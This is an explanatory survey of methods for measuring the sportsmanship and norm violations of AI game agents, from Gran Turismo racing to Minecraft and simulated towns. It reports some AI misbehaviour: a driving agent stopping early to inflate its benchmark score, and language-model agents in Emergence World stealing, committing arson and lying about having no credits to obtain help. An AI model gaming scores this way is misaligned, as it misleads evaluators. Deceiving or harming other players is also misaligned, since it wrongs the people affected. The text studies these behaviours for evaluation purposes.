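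Suppose an agent is in contact for half a second in each of 80 races and for 10 seconds in each of the other 20. In 10 of those 20 it forces its way to a huge lead, and in the other 10 it wrecks its own race. Its contact time averages 2.4 seconds over all 100 races. If the 20 rough races are its 10 best and 10 worst results, averaging only the middle half of its results excludes them all, and the average falls to 0.5 seconds. A steward would want to see the excluded races. Researchers could still use the middle half to compare speed, but they should measure conduct over every race and report the roughest races separately.

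### How often the video judge agrees with people

To test GPT-4.1 as a judge, Ma and colleagues asked ten people who knew Gran Turismo 7 to compare pairs of agents on video. They were given the same instruction as GPT-4.1 and didn't know which agent was which. Each person judged 20 to 30 pairs, and at least two people judged every pair.

Two judges who pick at random between two agents will agree half the time. The last column uses the formula for kappa to correct for this.

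| Who is compared | Agreement | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|
| One person with another | 78.54% | 0.57 |
| GPT-4.1 with people, using video and driving data | 74.14% | 0.48 |
| GPT-4.1 with people, using driving data only | 71.48% | 0.43 |
| GPT-4.1 with people, using video only | 62.96% | 0.26 |

With video alone, the model lost nearly half of its agreement beyond chance, even though the people also had only video. Most of its success came from the recorded positions and speeds, which a rule check could also use.

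A perfect judge could agree with people more often than they agree with each other, although Ma and colleagues suggest that agreement between people can be seen as an upper bound for the model. This is because two people disagree whenever only one of them is wrong. If every pair they judged had a correct answer and people made independent mistakes at the same rate, 78.54 percent agreement would mean that each person was right about 88 percent of the time, so a perfect judge would agree with them that often. On the same assumptions, GPT-4.1 would have been right about 82 percent of the time with both kinds of data and 67 percent with video alone.

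These figures don't measure how well anyone judges sportsmanship. The instruction put winning first, so a person could reasonably prefer an agent that finished far ahead after one shove to a polite agent that finished last. The agents had also received only a fifth of the full training, so many pairs may have differed mainly in basic skill. A fairer test of etiquette would use agents of similar speed and have judges decide only which one treated its rivals better.

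The judging method could also miss fouls. The races lasted 10 to 30 minutes, but the video model received only the first lap or the first three minutes, whichever was shorter. The system cut this footage into 15-second clips, and the video model described the two agents' clips side by side. A language model then read all the descriptions and had to choose a winner, with no ties allowed. The first lap suits an agent that has to pass 19 cars, but this method would miss a shove on the last lap. If the description of a clip left out a brief touch, the language model had no way to detect it. Ma and colleagues accepted some inaccuracy because they needed only a relative judgement.

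### Video models as referees

Other sports provide a more direct test of whether such models can recognize a foul. *RefereeBench* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested video models on 925 clips from 11 sports, not including motor racing. Certified referees wrote most of the questions and supplied the correct answers. The best model, ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.8, got 61 percent right, and GPT-5 got 55 percent. Most questions had four possible answers, so guessing would score about 25 percent. The models were fairly good at identifying the players involved but much worse at explaining which rule applied and finding the moment of the foul.

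The video models also reported fouls that had not happened. When Xu and colleagues showed Gemini 3 Flash clips of legal play, it reported a foul in 38 percent of them. When they asked which foul had occurred, it named one in 64 percent of the clips, although "no foul" was among the answers. Leading wording raised this to 77 percent. Anyone who uses such a model as a steward should therefore first ask, in neutral wording, whether there was a foul, and should test the model on plenty of clean racing.

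Adding sound raised Gemini 3 Flash's overall score from 61 to 77 percent. But the researchers found the clips by searching broadcast commentary for words such as "foul" and "penalty", so the commentators may have given away some answers. Game replays would not include such hints.

Newer models can match human preferences closely in other tasks. In *VideoGen-Agent* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro compared the quality of AI-generated videos and chose the same video as most human raters in 92 percent of 600 pairs. Agreement fell to 72 percent for videos that required specialized knowledge of procedures. Judging racing etiquette also requires specialized knowledge, so the lower figure may be the better guide.

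Judging road driving is closer to a steward's job, and general-purpose models did little better than chance at it. *DriveJudge* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested models on pairs of possible paths for a car. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 chose the path that people preferred in about 55 percent of cases, and a standard score built from fixed rules did so in 56.5 percent. The researchers' own system, which combines a trained vision-language model with rule checks, reached 82.8 percent.

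Their model doesn't score the driving itself. It looks at the scene and decides which of seven rule checks apply, and ordinary code then calculates the result of each check:

Score = Σ gₘwₘsₘ / Σ gₘwₘ

For each check m, sₘ is the result from 0 to 1, wₘ is the check's normal weight, and gₘ is the relevance the model assigns to the check, also from 0 to 1. In one example, a car moves into the opposite lane to get round roadworks. The fixed rules penalize it heavily for leaving its lane, but the model drops that check and the car gets full marks.

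The same approach could help when one racing driver forces another off the track. Suppose the victim scores 1 for avoiding contact, 1 for progress and 0 for staying on the track. With fixed, equal weights, the overall score is 0.67. If the model recognizes that the driver had nowhere else to go and drops the track check, the score rises to 1. Code still provides the precise measurements, which matters because the models were poor at judging exact positions. A model that Sun and colleagues trained to score the driving directly was worse than the version with rule checks at separating reasonable driving from bad driving.

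The evidence comes from recorded road scenes, where other drivers could not react to the chosen path. Sun and colleagues suggest their system could also serve as a reward function. In racing, that would raise the same problem Sophy's developers had with blame rules, because an agent might learn to create situations where the model skips a check.

### Teaching a reward function from rankings

Human judgements can also shape a reward function before anyone trains an agent with it. The trajectory alignment coefficient measures how well a reward function agrees with people's choices between recorded drives. For each pair, a program checks whether the reward function gives the higher score to the drive that people preferred. If there are no ties, the coefficient is

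(agreements − disagreements) / number of pairs

A reward function that agrees with people on 9 pairs out of 10 scores 0.8. One that agrees on half of them scores 0.

Ma and colleagues used this coefficient as the filter in their system, but with GPT-4.1's choices instead of people's. They later found that it took about 100 comparisons for the coefficient to predict the model's preferences between agents clearly better than chance. Each run of their system collected only 10 comparisons in each of four rounds, so they concluded that the filter had probably not helped much.

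Muslimani and colleagues first tested whether the coefficient could help people set weights by hand. They used Lunar Lander, a game in which a spacecraft must land between two flags. Eleven specialists adjusted eight weights, and six of the specialists could see the coefficient after every change. Agents trained with those six specialists' weights landed on the target in 63 percent of attempts on average, compared with 20 percent for the other five. The work was still slow, taking 44 adjustments per person with the coefficient and 50 without it.

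For Gran Turismo, a program therefore learned the weights from experts' rankings of recorded races. The recordings came from an adjustable agent like the one Capobianco and colleagues describe, and the experts compared only races in the same car. The program used a smoothed version of the coefficient so that it could improve the weights in small steps. Smoothing also gives little influence to pairs that the reward function ranks badly wrong, so a few mistaken rankings affect the weights less.

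The aggressive reward functions had a coefficient of 0.77, but the timid ones had one of about −0.27. If there were no ties, the timid functions agreed with the experts on only about 37 percent of pairs. Even so, the agents trained with them drove more timidly. One likely reason for the low score is that the program could change only the collision and overtaking weights and could not make either negative, so it could remove the reward for overtaking but not penalize it. The fixed reward for progress may also still have favoured the bolder drives.

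The coefficient therefore measures how well a reward function sorts old recordings, which may not predict how an agent trained with it will drive. Ma and colleagues adjusted the weights of two poor reward functions until their scores on recorded races almost perfectly matched those of the best one. In one case, the retrained agent finished higher but had more collisions than those scores had led them to expect.

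A ranking also doesn't show where acceptable driving ends. An expert can rank five races from most aggressive to most timid even if all five are clean or all deserve penalties. To set a limit, the experts would have to mark which races a steward would penalize.

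## How many encounters, and against whom, a verdict needs

A foul count means little unless it is divided by the number of chances the agent had to foul. The choice of denominator can change which of two agents has the higher foul rate, and a rate based on only a few fouls is very uncertain whatever the denominator.

### What to divide by

Suppose two agents each drive 20 races of 50 kilometres, with 150 corners per race. One starts at the front, pulls away from the field and has only two encounters per race, while the other starts last and has 40.

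| | Starts first | Starts last |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters in 20 races | 40 | 800 |
| Fouls in 20 races | 2 | 16 |
| Fouls per race | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Fouls per 100 km | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| Fouls per 1,000 corners | 0.7 | 5.3 |
| Fouls per 100 encounters | 5 | 2 |

The leader commits one-eighth as many fouls per race, but its foul rate per encounter is two and a half times higher. Measuring fouls per kilometre or per corner corrects for long races and twisty tracks, but not for the absence of nearby cars. Similarly, Wurman and colleagues note that in October 2021 the human drivers could not catch Sophy once it had a small lead. The leading car's later laps are therefore weak evidence about its manners.

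iRacing uses corners. It gives each track a multiplier, so that one incident weighs about the same on a short track with six corners as on the Nürburgring Nordschleife, which has dozens. A driver gets credit for completed corners even with nobody nearby. iRacing also charges only the highest penalty when several incidents follow each other very quickly. Anyone counting an agent's fouls needs a similar rule, or one crash may enter the total three times.

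Road safety researchers have proposed a denominator closer to encounters. *Some implications of an event-based definition of exposure* (2015) defines exposure as events that could lead to an accident, such as those that bring road users close together. Risk is then the share of those events that end in an accident. Bulla-Cruz, Laureshyn and Lyons (2020), in *Event-based road safety assessment*, applied the idea to a roundabout by dividing the number of traffic conflicts by the number of encounters.

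In racing, researchers must decide where one encounter ends and the next begins. If two cars run nose to tail for ten laps, a rule based only on distance would count one encounter. Counting each corner they take within, say, 20 metres of each other would give a better idea of how often a foul was possible. Researchers should choose the rule before they see the results, because a stricter definition of closeness leaves fewer encounters and usually raises the foul rate.

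Bjørnskau and Ingebrigtsen (2015) accept that such events are the best measure in theory, but warn that they can hide the behaviour that creates accidents, and often prefer distance. An agent that dives at every gap might have 60 encounters per race and foul in 1 percent of them, while a more patient one has 10 and fouls in 2 percent. The first agent has the better rate per encounter, but other drivers suffer 0.6 fouls per race from it, against 0.2 from the second. A report should therefore give fouls both per encounter and per race.

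The verdict can also depend on which kind of event is counted. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarizes a study by Kusano and colleagues of 7.1 million miles driven by Waymo's driverless cars. The cars' rate of crashes with a reported injury was 80 percent lower than that of human drivers, but their rate of crashes reported to the police was only 55 percent lower. A racing agent could likewise compare well on heavy collisions and less well on light ones, or attack fairly but defend unfairly.

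### What three penalties can show

At the Circuit de la Sarthe in October 2021, stewards gave Sophy two penalties for contact and the humans one. Three penalties cannot split evenly, so if each had been equally likely to go to either side, Sophy would have received more penalties than the humans half the time.

This calculation assumes equal exposure, which is a reasonable starting point for a race between two teams because every encounter between a Sophy car and a human car counts once for each side. The assumption is not exact, since one side may do most of the attacking, and one team may have more encounters between teammates than the other.

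A second race with the same split would bring Sophy to four penalties out of six, and chance alone would produce four or more 34 percent of the time. If the ratio stayed at 2 to 1, that probability would fall below 5 percent after about 30 penalties, 20 of them against Sophy, which would take ten races at three penalties per race.

A count of two penalties gives only a rough estimate of Sophy's true average. If penalties occur independently and at a steady rate, the 95 percent confidence interval for that average runs from about 0.24 to 7.2 per race. Sophy would get two or fewer penalties in 2.5 percent of races if its true average were 7.2, and two or more in 2.5 percent of races if it were 0.24. The humans' single penalty gives an interval from about 0.03 to 5.6, which lies almost entirely within Sophy's.

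These intervals are exact. A common shortcut takes the count plus or minus 1.96 times its square root. Here that gives −0.8 to 4.8, but the number of penalties can't be negative. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report on testing driverless cars, use the shortcut only when they expect more than 30 events.

### How many encounters are enough

An agent with no fouls may simply not have raced enough. If its true foul rate is p, the chance of n clean encounters in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives

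n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

An agent that commits no fouls in 300 encounters could still have a foul rate of up to about 1 percent, and ruling out a rate of 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 clean encounters. Kalra and Paddock used the same calculation to show that driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to demonstrate a fatality rate no higher than that of human drivers. Racing fouls are far more common than fatal crashes, so testers can collect enough data.

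Comparing two agents takes more encounters. Suppose one fouls in 1 percent of encounters (p₁) and the other in 2 percent (p₂). For an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm when there is none, each agent needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Distinguishing an agent that fouls in 1 percent of encounters from one that fouls in 2 percent takes about 2,300 encounters each, in which they would commit about 23 and 46 fouls. If the 1 percent is a fixed limit and not another agent's measured rate, about 1,000 encounters are enough. Estimating a rate to within 20 percent of its value takes 96 fouls by Kalra and Paddock's formula, or about 9,600 encounters at a rate of 1 percent.

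All these figures assume independent encounters, but encounters in the same race often involve the same rival, who may still be angry about an earlier one. Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the sample by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of encounters per race and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. With 20 encounters per race and a correlation of only 0.05, the multiplier is 1.95, so the 2,300 encounters become about 4,500, or 225 races for each agent.

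Counting near misses instead of fouls could reduce the number of encounters needed. If near misses occur in 10 percent of one agent's encounters and 20 percent of another's, the same formula gives about 200 encounters per agent, before any correction for correlation. But researchers would first have to show that agents with more near misses also commit more fouls.

The encounters should also come from races the team didn't use to select its policy, because the policy with the cleanest record in the selection races may have been partly lucky.

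### Reporting fouls together with results

A timid agent can get a perfect score even when fouls are measured against the number of encounters. An early version of Sophy, which pulled over and waited for everyone to pass, would have met plenty of cars and fouled none.

A benchmark for simulated city driving shows how easily this can happen. CARLA's driving score multiplied the percentage of the route completed by a penalty factor that shrank with every infraction. Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, worked out what happens when infractions occur at a steady rate:

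Score = 100 · x · I^(Lx)

Here x is the fraction of the route completed, L is the route's length in kilometres, and I is the factor by which an average kilometre's infractions multiply the score. For their agent, L is 10.3 and I is 0.43, so the score peaks at x = 0.115, after about 1.2 kilometres. They made the agent stop after about 1.5 kilometres, which cut its route completion from 69 percent to 11 percent but raised its score from 0.96 to 5.10.

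Zimmerlin and colleagues proposed using the infraction rate, so that the score becomes 100 · x · I and rises steadily with distance. *PlanT 2.0* (2025) adopted a normalized score for long routes for the same reason. CARLA's organizers later changed the penalty factor to 1 / (1 + a weighted count of infractions), according to *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026). At a steady infraction rate, this score also rises with distance, so a car can no longer improve its score by stopping early.

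For racing, keeping the two measures separate and plotting them is clearer. In the eight-car team races used to test Sophy, a team can score from 10, if its cars take the last four places, to 29. The table lists four invented agents.

| Agent | Team score | Fouls per 100 encounters |
|---|---|---|
| Timid | 10 | 0.1 |
| Balanced | 20 | 1 |
| Barging | 21 | 6 |
| Clumsy | 14 | 5 |

Score is on the horizontal axis and fouls are on the vertical one, so the best agents are towards the bottom right. The clumsy agent can be ruled out because the balanced one scores more and fouls less. Among the other three, higher scores come with more fouls. The barging agent scores one point more than the balanced one but commits five more fouls per 100 encounters. The timid agent would rank first if only fouls counted, and the barging agent would if only points did.

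Wurman and colleagues drew plots like this for their experiments with penalties and training opponents. Lee and colleagues also showed how individual races were distributed by winning margin and contact time, so readers can see whether an agent wins cleanly or alternates between clean losses and rough wins.

Ma and colleagues combined the two measures by giving last place to any agent that exceeded the conduct limits. This rule gives an agent no reason to be timid, since hanging back also loses places. But it treats an agent just inside the limits as no worse than one that never touches anybody.

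### Choosing the opponents

Converting incident counts to rates is not enough to make a comparison fair. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) makes this point about driverless cars, whose crash rates depend on where and in what conditions they drive. In racing, opponents are a large part of the conditions, and each kind of opponent produces different encounters.

Copies of the agent are the easiest opponents to obtain. Wurman and colleagues ran 100 races between two Sophy policies to map where on the Sarthe track passes occurred. A similar map of encounters would show which corners a test had hardly covered. Copies are equally fast, so they can fight for position over long distances, but they rarely expose each other to unfamiliar driving.

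The game's built-in AI provides a consistent standard across tests, but it is slow, so the agent soon passes everyone and has nobody left to defend against. Most collisions at Sarthe happen at the first corner, so extra laps would add many kilometres but few risky encounters. Lee and colleagues varied the opponents' engine power and weight by up to 25 percent in training, but not in the evaluation. Testers could keep this variation and give some opponents more power, so that the agent would have to defend.

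Testing against aggressive opponents shows whether an agent stays fair under pressure and whether it gives up too easily. Testers need to judge who was at fault in these encounters, because a raw contact count would penalise the agent for its opponents' behaviour.

Only human opponents can show how the agent treats people, and they should include beginners and average players as well as champions. Suppose an agent fouls in 0.5 percent of encounters with experts and 4 percent of those with beginners, who brake in unexpected places. In a public lobby where beginners account for 70 percent of encounters and experts the rest, the overall rate would be about 3 percent, but testing only against experts would give 0.5 percent. Testers should report each group's rate separately and weight the rates by how often the agent will meet each group.

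People also change during a test. *Some implications of an event-based definition of exposure* proposes that road users learn from repeated events, so their risk per event falls. A driver who has spent an evening racing Sophy may know when to leave it room, while Sophy's policy stays fixed. Tests with new drivers would show how Sophy behaves toward people who have never raced against it.

A defensible claim would include the test conditions, the opponents, the number of encounters and the results. For example, a report could state that an agent starting mid-grid at one track, against average human players, committed 12 fouls in 1,500 encounters and finished fourth on average. The foul rate is then 0.8 percent, with a 95 percent interval of about 0.4 to 1.4 percent if the encounters were independent.

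### Staging rare situations

Some situations seldom arise in ordinary races, which Wurman and colleagues call the exposure problem. A slingshot pass, for instance, requires following closely behind an opponent on a long straight, which may happen a few times in a race or not at all. *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024) describes a similar problem for driverless cars, whose most dangerous situations are rare and highly varied.

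Testers can start the cars in the situation they want to study. Suppose two cars enter a chicane side by side once in every five races at Sarthe. Collecting 300 cases would take 1,500 races of about 23 minutes, or roughly 570 hours on one PlayStation, because the game runs only in real time. Staging 300 cases of 30 seconds each would take two and a half hours. The testers should vary the speeds, gaps and lines, since 300 identical starts would reveal little more than one.

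Staged tests measure how often the agent fouls once it is in a situation, while natural races also measure how often it gets into that situation. If an agent fouls in 10 percent of staged chicane entries, but such entries make up only 1 percent of its natural encounters, they add 0.1 percentage points to its overall rate. Reporting 10 percent as its foul rate would be unfair, but reporting only the overall rate would hide a serious weakness. A considerate driver may also avoid the problem by backing off before the chicane, which a test that starts with the cars already side by side doesn't measure.

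Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, combined naturalistic and adversarial testing in simulated highway driving. Most of the surrounding cars behaved as recorded human drivers did, but at selected moments one of them made a difficult move. The researchers then corrected for having made such moves more common. Their method estimated natural accident rates as accurately as ordinary simulation, with orders of magnitude less driving.

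Suppose human opponents in a race brake unusually early at 1 corner in 1,000, and the testers raise this to 1 in 10. To correct for this, each resulting foul counts as 0.001 / 0.1, or one hundredth of a foul. If the agent runs into an early braker 20 times in 10,000 test corners, the natural rate of this foul is 20 × 0.01 / 10,000, or 2 per 100,000 corners. Observing 20 such fouls in natural races would take about a million corners.

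The correction requires an accurate estimate of how often people brake early. Feng and colleagues took their frequencies from large recordings of driving in Michigan. Racing researchers would need recordings of online races at each skill level, and even then the estimate might be wrong if people brake differently when they know an artificial driver is behind them.

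## Measuring griefing and norm violations in shared game worlds

In racing, most complaints about an agent concern two cars competing for the same piece of road. Players in an open world such as Minecraft, where they gather materials and build with blocks, can wrong each other in many more ways, such as emptying a chest, burning down a house, killing someone's animals, breaking a promise or standing in the way. These worlds have no finishing order to show who did well, and often no official is watching. Researchers have tried asking people to judge recordings, measuring what other players lose, studying who gets punished and counting offences in the game's own records.

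### Building a house without harming the village

In 2021 and 2022, the MineRL BASALT competition challenged teams to build agents for four Minecraft tasks. In *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021) explain that they described the tasks only in words because a reward function would be too hard to write. They hoped such work would eventually lead to agents that could help people on public servers while following each server's norms and customs.

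*Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) reproduces the instructions for the two tasks that take place in a village. In one, the agent must build a house in the local style "without harming the village in the process". In the other, it must build a pen and lure two animals of the same kind into it, and is told "Don't harm the village." The instructions list "taking animals from existing pens, damaging existing houses or farms, and attacking villagers" as examples of harm.

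Agents are allowed to reshape the ground, remove blocks they misplaced, and kill animals of the wrong kind that wander into the new pen, so a check that counted every broken block or dead animal would penalize agents for following the instructions.

For the 2022 competition, 65 paid judges who had passed a Minecraft quiz watched pairs of videos, each pair starting in the same world. *BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) gives the full questionnaire. For both village tasks, judges answered "Did the player harm the village?" for each player, with the three examples repeated. For the house, they also compared the two players on location, style, looks and how human they seemed. Finally, judges chose the better player overall, or a draw, and explained why in at least 100 characters.

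The organizers ranked agents using only the judges' overall choices, which they fed into TrueSkill, a rating system that estimates skill from wins, losses and draws. A judge could report that a player had harmed the village and still prefer that player, so an agent that built an attractive house from its neighbour's walls could have won.

The ratings also have no meaning outside the group of agents compared, as Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*. On the house task in 2022, the best program scored 1.11, two expert humans scored 2.28 and 2.34, and an agent acting at random scored −1.16. Such scores can't show whether an agent damages one village in ten or nine in ten.

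### What the answers about harm can show

The question about harm is more useful for this purpose because it asks about each player separately. The organizers released all 3,049 comparisons, including 1,645 from the village tasks, so anyone can calculate how often judges reported harm by each agent. Milani and colleagues plot these answers as bars for six of the agents but don't give the figures. They write that no learning algorithm outperformed the humans on any question, which would include the one about harm.

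They also suggest a sanity check on the judges' answers. The random agent should do badly on everything except avoiding harm, because it achieves almost nothing. Its conduct score, like the timid early Sophy's, needs to be read alongside a task score.

These data provide few independent tests of each agent for calculating harm rates, because the organizers used about ten starting worlds per task. If an agent contributed one video per world and harmed no village in any of the ten, its true harm rate could still be as high as 26 percent, by the formula for clean encounters in racing. Having more judges watch the same videos would make each verdict more reliable but would not add tests of the agent.

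Judges may also have missed some harm. They averaged a little over six minutes per house comparison, which included watching two videos and answering all the questions. A single human demonstration of the house task lasts about six and a half minutes. Unless the agents' videos were much shorter, many judges probably skipped through them or sped them up. The videos also show only the player's view, so judges would not see a cow escape through a gate the agent had left open behind it.

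Milani and colleagues list the possible answers to the form's question about harm as left, right or both. A blank answer may therefore mean either that neither player did any harm or that the judge skipped the question.

Other evaluations of the same tasks left out harm. *Combining Learning from Human Feedback and Knowledge Engineering to Solve Hierarchical Tasks* (Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues, 2021) describes the 2021 winning team's own comparison of agents and humans. Seven people filled in 268 forms about which player did the task best, which was fastest and which seemed most human, so a player could have destroyed a farm and still done well on all three.

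BASALT's villagers are computer-controlled, so the organizers decided what counted as harm and no human player lost anything. The competition therefore tests whether an agent can follow a vaguely worded rule, which is only part of getting along with other players.

### Measuring what the others lose

DeepMind's Melting Pot tests agents in small worlds that they share with agents they haven't met before. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Dueñez-Guzman and colleagues, 2021) introduced it with about 85 test scenarios. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes a version with more than 250, set in over 50 worlds. Researchers may train their agents in a world as much as they like, but the agents don't meet the fixed set of bots they will play with until the test.

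The agents under test outnumber the bots in some scenarios, while the bots are the majority in others, called visitor mode. Visitor scenarios can test whether an agent new to the group notices how the bots behave and adapts without further training.

The main score is the average reward of the agents under test, so it doesn't measure manners. An agent that takes everything can score well if the bots don't retaliate. For researchers who care about side effects, Agapiou and colleagues propose two secondary measures, the bots' average reward and how unequally any benefit or harm is spread among them. They did not use the total reward of all players as the main score because that total is always zero in a purely competitive game.

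The size of the harm depends on what the agent replaces. For example, in a world where seven bots live by picking berries, the eighth place can go to another bot, the agent under test, or nobody.

| Who takes the eighth place | Berries per bot for the other seven | Berries for the eighth player |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 44 | – |
| Another bot | 40 | 40 |
| The agent | 34 | 60 |

The other players end up with 70 fewer berries when the agent plays than when the eighth place is empty. But any eighth player eats some berries, and an ordinary bot would have left the others with 28 fewer. The agent therefore takes 42 more from them than the bot would, but gains only 20 more for itself, so the group ends up with 22 fewer berries than it would with the bot. A tester who used only the empty place as a baseline would count ordinary competition as misconduct.

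Even against the better baseline, lower scores for the other players don't prove a breach of etiquette, since a stronger player in a fair contest also lowers them. The measure also misses harm that the reward function leaves out. If bots earn points only for berries, someone can knock down their houses without affecting their scores.

### Learning a norm from who gets punished

Punishments provide some evidence of norms that nobody has written down. *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) introduces agents that learn from a shared record of who punished whom.

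One of their experiments puts 16 agents in a world with 384 berry sites. Each site grows red, green or blue berries, and an agent can replant a site in another colour. Half the agents get 2 points for a red berry, and the other half get 2 for a green one. Any other berry gives 1 point. At each step, an empty site produces a berry with a probability of 0.0000025 times the number of berries of its colour, so each colour grows faster as it becomes more common.

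The agents therefore do best by agreeing on one colour. If all 384 sites were empty and planted in the same colour, they would produce about 0.37 berries per step, compared with 0.12 if the three colours had equal shares. But the agents disagree about which colour is best, and planting takes time that an agent could spend eating while the others plant.

Agents can punish each other by firing a beam at close range. The first hit freezes the target for 25 steps and marks it for 50. If a second hit lands while the target is marked, the target loses 10 points and disappears for 25 steps. Each agent takes on the colour it last planted and may turn grey when it eats, so a grey agent has probably been eating without planting.

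Vinitsky and colleagues gave every agent a second neural network, a classifier that learned from the public record to predict whether the group would punish the agent in view. Each entry in the record contained what an agent saw when it had another within range, and whether it fired. Holding fire counted as approval. During training, an agent gained 0.2 points for firing when its classifier predicted punishment and lost 0.4 for firing when it didn't. The researchers froze the classifiers partway through training.

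They ran the experiment 20 times and compared the results with those of similar agents that received no such bonus or penalty:

- The most common colour's share of the berries rose above 50 percent on average.
- The group's total reward rose, even after subtracting the penalties for being hit.
- The number of hits did not noticeably fall, so the gain must have come from a change in when the agents fired.
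- Agents that deviated from the dominant colour became more likely to be hit.

In some runs, the group settled on blue, which no agent prefers. Agents had happened to plant blue early and punish those who planted nothing, and the classifiers then reinforced the habit. By the growth formula, an all-blue field could produce more than twice as many points as an even mixture if agents ate at random, so a norm that nobody would choose may be better than none. A blue norm is still worse than a red or green one, so the objection to D'Agostino that a convention can be bad also applies here.

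The researchers tested variations in a second world, where agents must clean up pollution. Agents that learned only from punishments they had seen themselves did better than those without classifiers, but not as well as those with the full public record. When the classifiers kept learning throughout, the group's reward rose early and then fell. One possible reason is that once punishment has eliminated a behaviour, the classifier gets no new examples of it and stops identifying it as forbidden.

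Bans, complaints and retaliation could serve as a similar record for judging an agent on a game server. But players also attack each other for gain, as these agents did when they fired at rivals to get their berries, so the record mixes punishment with competition. A lack of response also doesn't imply approval, because the owner of a demolished house may have been offline.

### Theft, arson and lies among language-model agents

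In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) ran five simulated towns for 15 days, with ten language model agents in each. Four of the towns each used a different model for all ten agents, and the fifth mixed the four models. The agents could move around, talk, trade, vote, punch each other, steal credits and set fire to buildings.

Every agent received explicit rules against theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding. The experiment therefore tested whether agents obey written rules, not whether they can work out unwritten ones. Most offences were easy to count because punching, stealing and arson each had their own command, and the researchers counted every successful use.

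The town of Claude agents had no such offences, and all ten agents survived. The Grok town lost all its agents within four days amid violence and arson. Everyone in the Gemini town survived, but offences accumulated throughout. The GPT-5-mini agents committed few offences, but they failed to cooperate and all died.

The table shows offences as a percentage of all actions.

| Model | In a town of its own | In the mixed town |
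|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0.04% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3% | 4.2% |

Akkil and colleagues conclude that an agent's conduct depends partly on the agents around it. The fall in Grok's rate is large enough to take seriously, although its own town lasted only a few days. The rise in Claude's rate is based on three offences by one agent. The figures come from one representative run per town. When the researchers repeated the runs, they saw the same broad patterns but different numbers.

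A model's offence rate can hide large differences between its agents. Two Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the mixed town's 237 offences, while a third Gemini agent committed three. Flora and Mira had similar totals, 114 and 102, but Flora took fewer actions, so its rate per action was two and a half times Mira's. The count also doesn't distinguish punches thrown in self-defence from other punches.

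Lies were harder to count because the software has no command for lying. A language model flagged 81 possible deceptions across the five towns, and the researchers checked them against account balances and other records. They confirmed 39, found 14 to be false alarms, and could not verify 17. The other 11 were part of deception experiments that the agents had openly declared. In some of the false alarms, the model had flagged true reports of theft or arson as made up, so a moderator who trusted the flags would have punished witnesses for telling the truth.

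The Claude town had no violence or theft, but it had the most confirmed deceptions, with 18. Typically, an agent told others that it had no credits left and would shut down without help, when its account showed that it still had credits.

Agents often discussed corrupt deals but rarely completed them. In the Grok town, agents made about 25 offers to buy votes and five offers of bribes. Across all five towns, the records confirmed only two vote purchases and no completed bribes. Sometimes the buyer never paid or the seller voted the opposite way. Counting deals from chat alone would have greatly overstated how many took place and missed the broken promises.

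Much of what researchers report about shared game worlds is anecdotal. Akkil and colleagues describe an agent that built a monument to dead companions, but a single case doesn't show how often agents behave that way. They also describe Project Sid, which ran large groups of agents in Minecraft for four hours. The findings they mention from it concern specialized roles, shared resources and the spread of religion, not theft or vandalism.

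BASALT, Melting Pot and Emergence World all tested agents without human players present, so their results can't show how often an agent would grief people on a public server. A video of an agent wrecking somebody's house would not show that either, because calculating a rate also requires knowing how many hours the agent played without griefing anyone.

### Measuring losses from a server log

A Minecraft server could provide that rate if it recorded who placed and broke each block, and when. A program can treat the last player to place a block as its owner. Whenever someone else breaks the block without permission, the program adds the time the owner would need to replace it:

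Loss per hour = Σ rᵦ / T

Here rᵦ is the time in seconds it takes to replace block b, and T is the number of hours the agent has played. Using replacement time makes a rare block count more than a handful of dirt. The same method works for items taken from chests and animals killed in pens, if the server records who owns them.

The agent's figure means little unless it is compared with the normal level of loss among human players on the same server, since people also break each other's blocks by accident. These players should be about as experienced as the people the agent will meet, and should play in the same area at similar times.

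The other baseline is an idle player, who logs in and does nothing. The formula always gives this player a loss of zero, but property can also be damaged without anyone breaking it directly. In Minecraft, for example, monsters called creepers approach players and explode. An agent that waits beside a house at night may draw a creeper to the wall, and the log would not attribute the damage to the agent. Testers can detect this by comparing everyone's total losses while the agent is online with their total losses while the idle player is online.

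Consent is the main confounder. Friends often pull down each other's walls while working on a shared project, and in the log this looks the same as vandalism. Suppose human players break 90 blocks an hour that belong to others, 88 of them with permission, and the agent breaks 60, all without permission. The raw count makes the agent look more considerate than the humans, but counting only the blocks broken without permission gives 60 for the agent and 2 for the humans.

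Testers can look for permission in land claims, team lists and earlier chat. If these records don't show whether the owner gave permission, testers can ask the owner, preferably without revealing whether an agent was responsible. Some games permit certain acts for everyone, as EVE Online does with theft.

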